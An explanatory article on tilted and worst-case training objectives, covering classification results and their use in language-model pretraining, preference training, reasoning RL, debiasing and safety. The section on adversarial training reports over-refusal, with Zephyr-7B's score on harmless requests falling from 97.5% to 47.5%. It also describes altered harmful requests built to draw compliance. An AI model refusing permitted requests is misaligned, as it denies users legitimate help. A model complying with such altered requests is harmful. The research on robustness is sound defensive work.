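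They also sorted 804,414 Reuters articles into four topics, training on a tenth of them at a time. At $\rho = 100{,}000$, recall for economics, the rarest topic, rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, while precision (the share of flagged articles that belong to the topic) fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At $\rho = 1{,}000{,}000$, precision fell to 74.8%.

### A moved threshold does almost as well

Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the HIV data with clean labels and the original class sizes. The table gives accuracy on new fragments.

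| Method | Cut (rare class) | Not cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.822 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| Focal loss | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.937 |
| CVaR | 0.844 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| Duchi and Namkoong's method | 0.844 | 0.966 | 0.939 |
| TERM, $t = 0.1$ | 0.840 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
| TERM, $t = 50$ | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| ERM, moved threshold | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Duchi and Namkoong's method, moved threshold | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.924 |

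The first five methods are within half a point of one another overall. On the rare class, they gain at most 2.2 points over ERM, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. The choice between them hardly matters on clean data with a mild imbalance.

TERM at $t = 50$ gains almost 10 points on the rare class and loses 1 point overall. A much simpler way to make that trade-off is to change the classifier's probability threshold, normally 0.5, after training. Li and colleagues moved it to 0.26 for ERM so that its rare-class accuracy on validation data matched TERM's. Because they matched the methods on the rare class, the fair comparison is on the common class and overall, where TERM was ahead by 0.8 and 0.7 points respectively, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

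That advantage is real but small. It probably arises because moving a threshold only shifts the boundary between the classes, whereas a tilt can also rotate it. Li and colleagues point out that TERM did as well as Duchi and Namkoong's method with a moved threshold, with one fewer setting. But ERM with a moved threshold also has only one setting, and trying a new threshold requires no retraining.

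### What a negative tilt costs and saves

With a negative tilt, the goal is nearly always a low population risk, since there is rarely a reason to give less weight to the losses of new users whom the model serves badly. The entropic risk is also much easier to estimate than with a positive tilt. If losses are never negative, every exponential $e^{tf}$ lies between 0 and 1, so no single example can distort their average by much. However, the entropic risk is biased as a measure of the population risk, and stays below it even with unlimited data.

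Aminian and colleagues limit this bias for losses that can be arbitrarily large. They assume that the expected value of $f^{1+\varepsilon}$ is at most $\kappa^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the losses have a finite variance, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ allow heavier tails, for which the variance can be infinite. Writing $R_P(t)$ for the entropic risk, they show that

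$$0 \;\le\; F - R_P(t) \;\le\; |t|^{\varepsilon}\,\kappa^{1+\varepsilon}$$

The upper bound follows from the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^{1+\varepsilon}$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$. We set $x = |t| f$, take expectations, apply $\log(1+y) \le y$, and divide by $t$.

A tilt closer to zero reduces the bias but increases the sampling error, because heavy tails begin to matter again. The two are in balance when $|t|$ is proportional to $N^{-1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, and the gap between the training objective and the population risk then shrinks like

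$$N^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the rate is $N^{-1/3}$, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of candidate models, which makes it weak for large families of models.

For a million clean examples, these tilts are around −0.001 or −0.0001, depending on $\varepsilon$ and before allowing for the scale of the loss, which is much smaller in magnitude than the −2 that Li and colleagues used against outliers. Corinna Cortes and colleagues had proved the same rate for the ordinary average, apart from a factor of $\log N$, so the theory gives little reason to expect a gain from tilting on clean data. Aminian and colleagues also found little gain in a test with heavy-tailed clean data, where the best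 tilt gave an average log loss of 0.0522 on new data, against 0.0525 for ERM.

If the training data are corrupted, the bound has an extra term, roughly $D/|t|$ when the tilt is small. Here $D$ is the total variation distance between the clean distribution and the one that produced the training data, defined as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a share $\tau$ of the training data are outliers, $D$ is at most $2\tau$. The extra term arises because replacing a share $\tau$ of the examples changes the average exponential by at most $\tau$, and dividing by $t$ magnifies the change. ERM has no such bound, because one outlier can change the average loss by any amount.

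The bias grows with the strength of the tilt while the cost of corruption falls, so the best tilt lies in between. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, and leaving out factors that are close to 1 at small tilts, the sum to minimise is

$$|t| + \frac{2\tau}{|t|}$$

which is lowest at $|t| = \sqrt{2\tau}$. With 2% outliers that is a tilt of −0.2 and a remaining error of 0.4, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. At strong tilts the left-out factors grow exponentially, so the bound becomes useless at both ends of the range.

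This bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose the outliers are so extreme that their exponentials are practically zero under every sensible model. The outliers then raise the tilted loss by $-\log(1-\tau)/|t|$, which is 0.11 for 20% outliers at $t = -2$. The increase is the same for all those models, so it doesn't affect which one training selects. This may partly explain why $t = -2$ works in practice even though the theory favours weaker tilts.

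### Choosing the tilt

Aminian and colleagues use this trade-off to choose the tilt. They estimate $\kappa$ and $D$, then pick the tilt that minimises the bias plus the error from corruption. They tested this rule with logistic regression on 1,000 points from two clusters, plus outliers far from both. With 350 outliers, the average log loss on clean data was 0.30 for ERM, 0.16 for the best tilt in a grid search and 0.20 for the rule. With 176 outliers, the losses were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.16.

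The rule did worse in linear regression when the outliers came from a Pareto distribution and made up 44% of the data. The error was 2.22 for ERM, 0.12 for the best tilt and 0.49 for the rule. The rule also needs clean data to estimate $\kappa$, and the share of outliers to estimate $D$. Anyone with clean data can use it to compare tilts directly, so for now the rule is more useful for explanation than for choosing a tilt.

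The usual method is a grid search, which means training with several tilts and comparing the models on held-out validation data. For positive tilts, Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200 and chose the fairest model whose average performance had not dropped. For outliers they used only −2, although Mai's experiments suggest the exact value can matter a lot.

The grid has to be that wide because the effect of a tilt depends on the scale of the loss. Li and colleagues used a tilt of 0.1 for the vehicle sensors, but for the credit records they reported results at both 10 and 200, since no single tilt was best. To narrow the search, it is sensible to train with ERM first, compute the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its losses, and choose tilts as multiples of $1/\sigma$. If two examples' losses differ by one standard deviation, the ratio of their weights is about 1.1 at $t\sigma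 = 0.1$ and about 20 at $t\sigma = 3$, whatever the units of the loss.

The validation measure has to be chosen as carefully as the grid. Tilted losses computed at different tilts are not comparable, so the builder has to score every model in the same way. To protect a group, the builder scores models by that group's accuracy, which requires validation examples with group labels. To resist outliers, the builder needs either clean validation data or a score that ignores extreme errors, such as a median. Otherwise the search will favour the model that best fits the corruption.

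Small groups also make the search noisy. A tenth of the HIV data contains about 136 fragments that the enzyme cuts. At 84% accuracy, the standard error on those fragments is about 3 percentage points, more than the gap between ERM and the first few alternatives in the table. With eight tilts compared on a single split, the best score may be due to chance, so averaging over several splits would help. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen tilt can magnify the effect of biased or corrupted data compared with ERM.

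### Tilting over the parameters instead of the examples

Tilting can also help on new data without reweighting any examples. A large network has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well. Some lie in flat regions, where a small change to the parameters barely affects the training loss, while elsewhere the same change raises it sharply. Networks in flat regions often do better on new data, though researchers still disagree about why and about how to measure flatness. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for flat regions by minimising the highest training loss within a small distance of the current parameters.

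Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2025), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, replace that maximum with a tilted average:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[e^{\,t\,F_N(\theta+\epsilon)}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random small change to the parameters and $F_N$ is the ordinary average training loss, so every example keeps the same weight. At $t = 0$ the objective is the average loss over the neighbourhood, and as $t$ grows it approaches the SAM objective. If one solution has losses of 0 and 0.6 at two neighbouring points and another has 0.3 at both, their average losses are equal, but at $t = 5$ their tilted losses are 0.47 and 0.30. The tilt still has an effect when the network interpolates the training data, because the loss at the changed parameters is not zero.

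The expectation over millions of parameters can't be computed exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from three to five samples per step. It makes each sample by randomly changing the parameters, then taking a short step in the direction that raises the loss. It weights the gradient at each sample by the exponential of the loss there. This takes 6 to 10 gradient computations per step, compared with one for ERM and two for SAM, so Li, Zhou and Bilmes gave several variants of SAM the same running time as the algorithm to make the comparison fair. The table shows test accuracy in percent on small photographs, with ResNet-18 used throughout.

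| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong labels | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| SAM | 76.5 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| Best SAM variant, equal running time | 77.5 | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| Tilted SAM | 77.8 | 70.0 | 73.6 |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from considering the neighbourhood at all, and the tilt itself adds between 0 and 0.7 points. The theory does not settle whether the benefits hold on new data either. Li, Zhou and Bilmes bound the gap between the tilted objective and the population risk. Their bound has no term for the number of candidate models, so it can hold only for parameters fixed before seeing the data.

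Gong and Li (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting*, adapt the idea to training without gradients. Computing gradients in a large model takes a lot of memory because many intermediate results must be stored, so their method, ZEST, computes only losses. It shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and moves towards the lower one. An earlier method of this kind, MeZO, in effect minimises the average loss over nearby parameter values, which is the case $t = 0$. ZEST weights the directions by the exponentials of their losses and uses no more memory than MeZO.

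Gong and Li also explain what the tilt changes. Suppose the loss is quadratic around two equally low minima, with curvatures of 2.4 and 0.4 along the two axes at the first and 2.0 and 0.8 at the second. If the random changes to the parameters have a variance of 0.1 in each direction, the average loss around each minimum exceeds the loss at that minimum by 0.14, because the excess depends only on the sum of the curvatures. With a tilt of $t = 3$, the excess is 0.23 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the tilted objective is lower at the minimum whose steepest direction is less steep. In a similar two-dimensional test, MeZO ended at the steeper minimum and ZEST at the other.

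On eight language tasks with a small model, RoBERTa-base, ZEST gained at most 2 points over MeZO with clean labels and up to 5.9 points with 30% wrong labels. Methods that use gradients still did clearly better on most of these tasks. On one question-matching task with clean labels, for example, ordinary gradient descent reached 84.0% and ZEST 72.6%. ZEST is therefore mainly useful when memory is short. Gong and Li chose $t$ from 1, 5 and 20 using validation data. They suggest trying 1 first, since it matched or beat MeZO in seven of eight settings and lost by 0.1 points in the other.

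## How are non-average objectives used in training language models?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text by minimising the average log loss over tokens. Later training stages adjust the model using people's preferences between replies, or rewards for correct answers. Researchers have replaced the average at all of these stages, using different losses and groups at each. Interpolation is less of an obstacle to these objectives in pretraining than in image classification, because much text is unpredictable and the training loss stays well above zero.

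### Choosing the mixture of pretraining text

Pretraining text comes from many sources, or domains, and developers must decide how much of each to include. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) does this using group DRO, with domains as the groups. The loss it uses for each domain is an excess loss, here the model's loss minus that of a reference model. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 on chat logs and 1.5 on code, and the reference model's is 2.9 and 1.0. Chat logs have the higher loss, but code has the higher excess loss (0.5 against 0.1), so one update with a step size of 1 moves equal weights to 0.60 for code and 0.40 for chat logs.

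The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on the excess losses, and record the domain weights.
3. Discard the proxy, average its weights over the whole run, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The large model therefore trains with ordinary ERM on a mixture chosen using group DRO. Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture for one with 8 billion. The table shows log loss per token on held-out text from The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains.

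| Mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model | Worst domain | Mean over domains |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's default | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| DoReMi, proxy of 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| DoReMi, proxy of 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

The worst case, the average and every individual domain improved, even though the method sharply cut the share of many domains. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few samples, and that training on the text in between improves results on all domains. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reading tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the search used 8% as much computation as the main training run. On a second dataset with only eight domains, one round of the method did no better than equal weights,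 but a second round matched weights that developers had tuned on the test tasks.

The larger proxy gave a worse mixture, and it also did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which multiplies the losses by the weights instead of sampling more text from the domains with larger weights.

Later work has moved away from the worst case. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports that DoGE, which directly targets average loss on held-out text, gave a lower average loss than DoReMi. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that mixtures tuned on small models may not suit large ones. By July 2026, *CausalMix* (2026) was using DoReMi as a baseline, alongside a method that trains many small models on different mixtures and predicts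 the best mixture by regression. The original idea is still used in robotics, where *ProMix* (2026) chose a mixture of training data in 11 GPU-hours with a 15-million-parameter proxy, then tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Protecting the worst-served raters

After pretraining, developers often show people two replies to the same prompt and train the model towards the one they prefer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each such pair has a margin

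$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is the log loss of predicting which reply the rater preferred.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average loss with the highest average loss of any group of raters. How much this raises the overall average depends on whether the model is given the rater's group. Suppose it isn't, and 90% of raters prefer reply A while 10% prefer reply B. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts A with a probability of 90%, which gives the majority a loss of 0.11, the minority a loss of 2.30, and an average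 of 0.33. The worst-group objective moves the prediction to 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69 and roughly doubles the average. Ramesh and colleagues include the group in the prompt, so the model can learn a different prediction for each group.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They treated the most common answer in a country as the preferred reply and a random other answer as the rejected one. Over five runs, the worst-performing country had a lower loss and a higher accuracy under the worst-case objective than under the average objective, and the gap between the best- and worst-performing countries narrowed. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective can lower average performance, and that it helps little when the groups are equally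 large and equally hard to learn.

A strict worst-group rule can also leave the worst-served group worse off than a softer rule would. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining several groups' preferences into one reward. In one comparison, the worst-served group had an alignment score of about 0.28 when the reward counted only the least satisfied group, and 0.31 under a softer rule.

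### When the rater is wrong

A pair can have a high loss because the model serves that rater badly or because the rater made a mistake. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the model always gives the better reply a probability of 90%. The loss is 0.11 on correct pairs and 2.30 on wrong ones. The wrong pairs get half of the total weight at a tilt of 1 and 1.2% at a tilt of −1.

Dr. DPO, a method derived from distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the tilted loss with a negative tilt. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside Ramesh and colleagues' method on questions about European financial regulation. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 359 preference pairs and tested it on 100 questions. Three AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a fixed program checked the legal citations against the regulators' answers.

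| Training | Judges' score | Citation score (F1) | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 0.245 | – |
| Imitating good answers | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.1 |
| DPO | 2.09 | 0.229 | 1.6 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.07 | 0.223 | 1.9 |
| Worst-group preference training | 2.06 | 0.229 | 1.8 |

Neither alternative to the average beat plain DPO overall, and with 100 questions the differences among the last three rows are too small to rank them. Because these are average scores, they can show overall performance lost by protecting a group, but not how much that group gains. The judges gave the highest score to the model that cited most, though most of its extra citations were unsupported. Two of the three judges agreed on citation quality hardly more often than chance. If such judges supply the losses, putting extra weight on the worst-scored answers partly rewards padding.

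*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that preference labels are inherently noisy and that collecting more of them is unlikely to help. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, therefore treat rater error and neglected groups as separate problems. Their method reweights groups towards the worst one, but within a group it lets an adversary flip each label with a probability of up to $\rho$. For a pair with a positive margin, the worst-case loss is

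$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\, m$$

because flipping a label raises the loss by exactly $m$. Large margins now carry a penalty, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred reply a probability of $1-\rho$. If up to 10% of labels may be wrong, the model should be 90% sure and no more. This guards against rater error without treating high-loss pairs as either important or mistaken.

### Difficulty levels as groups

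In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model usually writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them, so nobody has to label the groups. Problems move between bins as the model improves. The objective is the group-level tilted loss with equal shares for all bins, plus a constant. In practice, the method multiplies each problem's training signal by an exponential of its bin's recent loss, up to a cap.

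Another experiment kept the weights equal and gave some bins more attempts per problem, without changing the total number of attempts. If two equally common bins have training signals with variances of 1 and 9, and the budget averages four attempts per problem, the noise is lowest with two attempts per problem in the first bin and six in the second. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

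| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Reweighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a separate test on maths problems, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6% with one attempt per problem. Average accuracy also rose, probably because the model has little left to learn from problems it already solves. But reallocating attempts did about as well as changing the objective, and Panaganti and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run, which can make a method whose scores fluctuate look better than it is.

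Reweighting cannot do much for the hardest problems, because the training algorithm scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. If one answer in four is right, it scores about +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every score is zero, so a larger weight has no effect. The scores for one problem always add up to zero, so the loss that sets the bin weights is also close to zero at first, however hard the problem. Differences between bins appear as the model moves away from the version that generated the answers, and they may reflect something other than difficulty.

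### Stereotypes

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned BERT and three related models to fill in missing words in sentences that mention people of various kinds. The loss is log loss on the missing word, and the sentences are grouped by topic, such as gender, race and religion. A small extra network sorts the sentences into these groups, with more weight on rare topics, and the objective concentrates on the highest losses within the groups. In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one.

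| Model | Stereotype score: ERM | Group DRO | Robust Debias | Language score: ERM | Group DRO | Robust Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 58.6 | 54.9 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

The new method reduced stereotyping in all four models without reducing their language ability, while plain group DRO made no real difference to BERT or DistilBERT. Gandhi and colleagues trained each model once per method, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. It is also unclear why the method should work. It treats all sentences about gender as one group, rather than separating those about women from those about men, and the objective evens out how well the model predicts words across topics. A model could predict words equally well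 on every topic and still prefer stereotyped words.

### Hard cases in adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. An algorithm alters harmful requests to make the model more likely to comply, and training then teaches the model to refuse them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep this procedure but replace the average loss over the altered requests with EVaR, the worst-case average within a KL budget, plus a small penalty. Their method doesn't use groups, and the tilt adjusts to each batch.

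The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, where the average attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6% with one of the base methods, while the average score on ordinary tasks stayed at about 74%. The same combination on Zephyr-7B cut the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5% because the model refused too many of them. With a fixed tilt, Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 53.6% in one setting, which was worse than with no reweighting.

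The best KL budget was small, around 0.1, and larger budgets did worse. A budget of 0.1 corresponds to an EVaR with $\alpha = 0.9$, which gives a guarantee for subsets that make up at least 90% of a batch. Zhang and colleagues tested with 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the result for each type of attack by 2.5 percentage points. They add that giving known attacks extra weight does not protect against very different ones.

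### Failures that happen once in 100,000 replies

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 times. Its loss is 10 on that reply and 0.2 on every other reply, so its average loss is 0.200098. Eliminating the dangerous reply would lower the average by 0.000098, or about 0.05%. A change to the model that doubled the number of dangerous replies but lowered the loss on all the others by 0.05% would leave the average almost unchanged.

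Noise also makes the difference hard to detect. If ordinary losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average falls to 0.000098 only after about 26 million replies. Yet a service that sends a billion replies a day would send 10,000 dangerous ones.

The tail objectives give the dangerous reply more weight. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$, the reply counts 100 times as much as in the average, but it still raises the objective by only 0.01. With the tilted loss, its share of the weight rises steeply with the tilt, from 0.1% at $t = 0.5$ to 15% at $t = 1$ and 96% at $t = 1.5$.

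These objectives can only reduce a failure that appears in the sampled replies. Only about 1% of batches of 1,000 replies contain it, and no choice of weights can help in the others. As the model improves, the failure becomes rarer, so even fewer batches contain it.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to reinforcement learning by training on the replies whose rewards fall in the lowest fraction $\alpha$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes the CVaR over the possible replies to each prompt and then averages over prompts. This protects against occasional bad replies to ordinary prompts, but if one prompt in 100,000 always gets a bad reply, averaging over prompts still dilutes that prompt's effect.

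Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, go looking for the failures instead of waiting for them. They aim to draw replies from the distribution

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If the loss is minus the reward, this is exponential tilting of the model's own replies, with $\beta$ as the tilt. In the example above, a tilt of 1 would turn the dangerous reply from one draw in 100,000 into about 15 in 100. Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly, so they train a second model to approximate it. The main model then learns to make those replies less likely while ordinary reinforcement learning continues.

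Zhao and colleagues first tried this on DistilGPT2, a very small model, with one prompt and replies of at most two tokens, so that they could compute the total probability of bad replies exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, though the two methods' average rewards were nearly identical. The new method needs about twice as much sampling per step, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair.

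Errors in the reward also matter most when failures are rare. If a reward model wrongly marks one good reply in 10,000 as dangerous, its false alarms outnumber the real failures in this example by ten to one. An objective that concentrates on the lowest rewards would then mostly train the model to avoid good replies, so someone has to check the lowest-scoring replies.

### Who uses these objectives?

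Most of these methods need someone to define the groups. Xie and colleagues defined domains by where the text came from, and they warn that with very fine domains DRO could put all the weight on a small set of worst-case examples. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the result with the larger DoReMi proxy is a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to larger models.

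Two of the methods come from large developers. Xie and colleagues, who wrote the DoReMi paper, were at Google DeepMind and Stanford, and Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent AI Lab. Both papers report research experiments, so they are good evidence that these companies have tried such objectives but no evidence that a released model depends on one. The DoReMi paper also reports that two earlier Google models, GLaM and PaLM, used data mixtures tuned on a set of downstream tasks.
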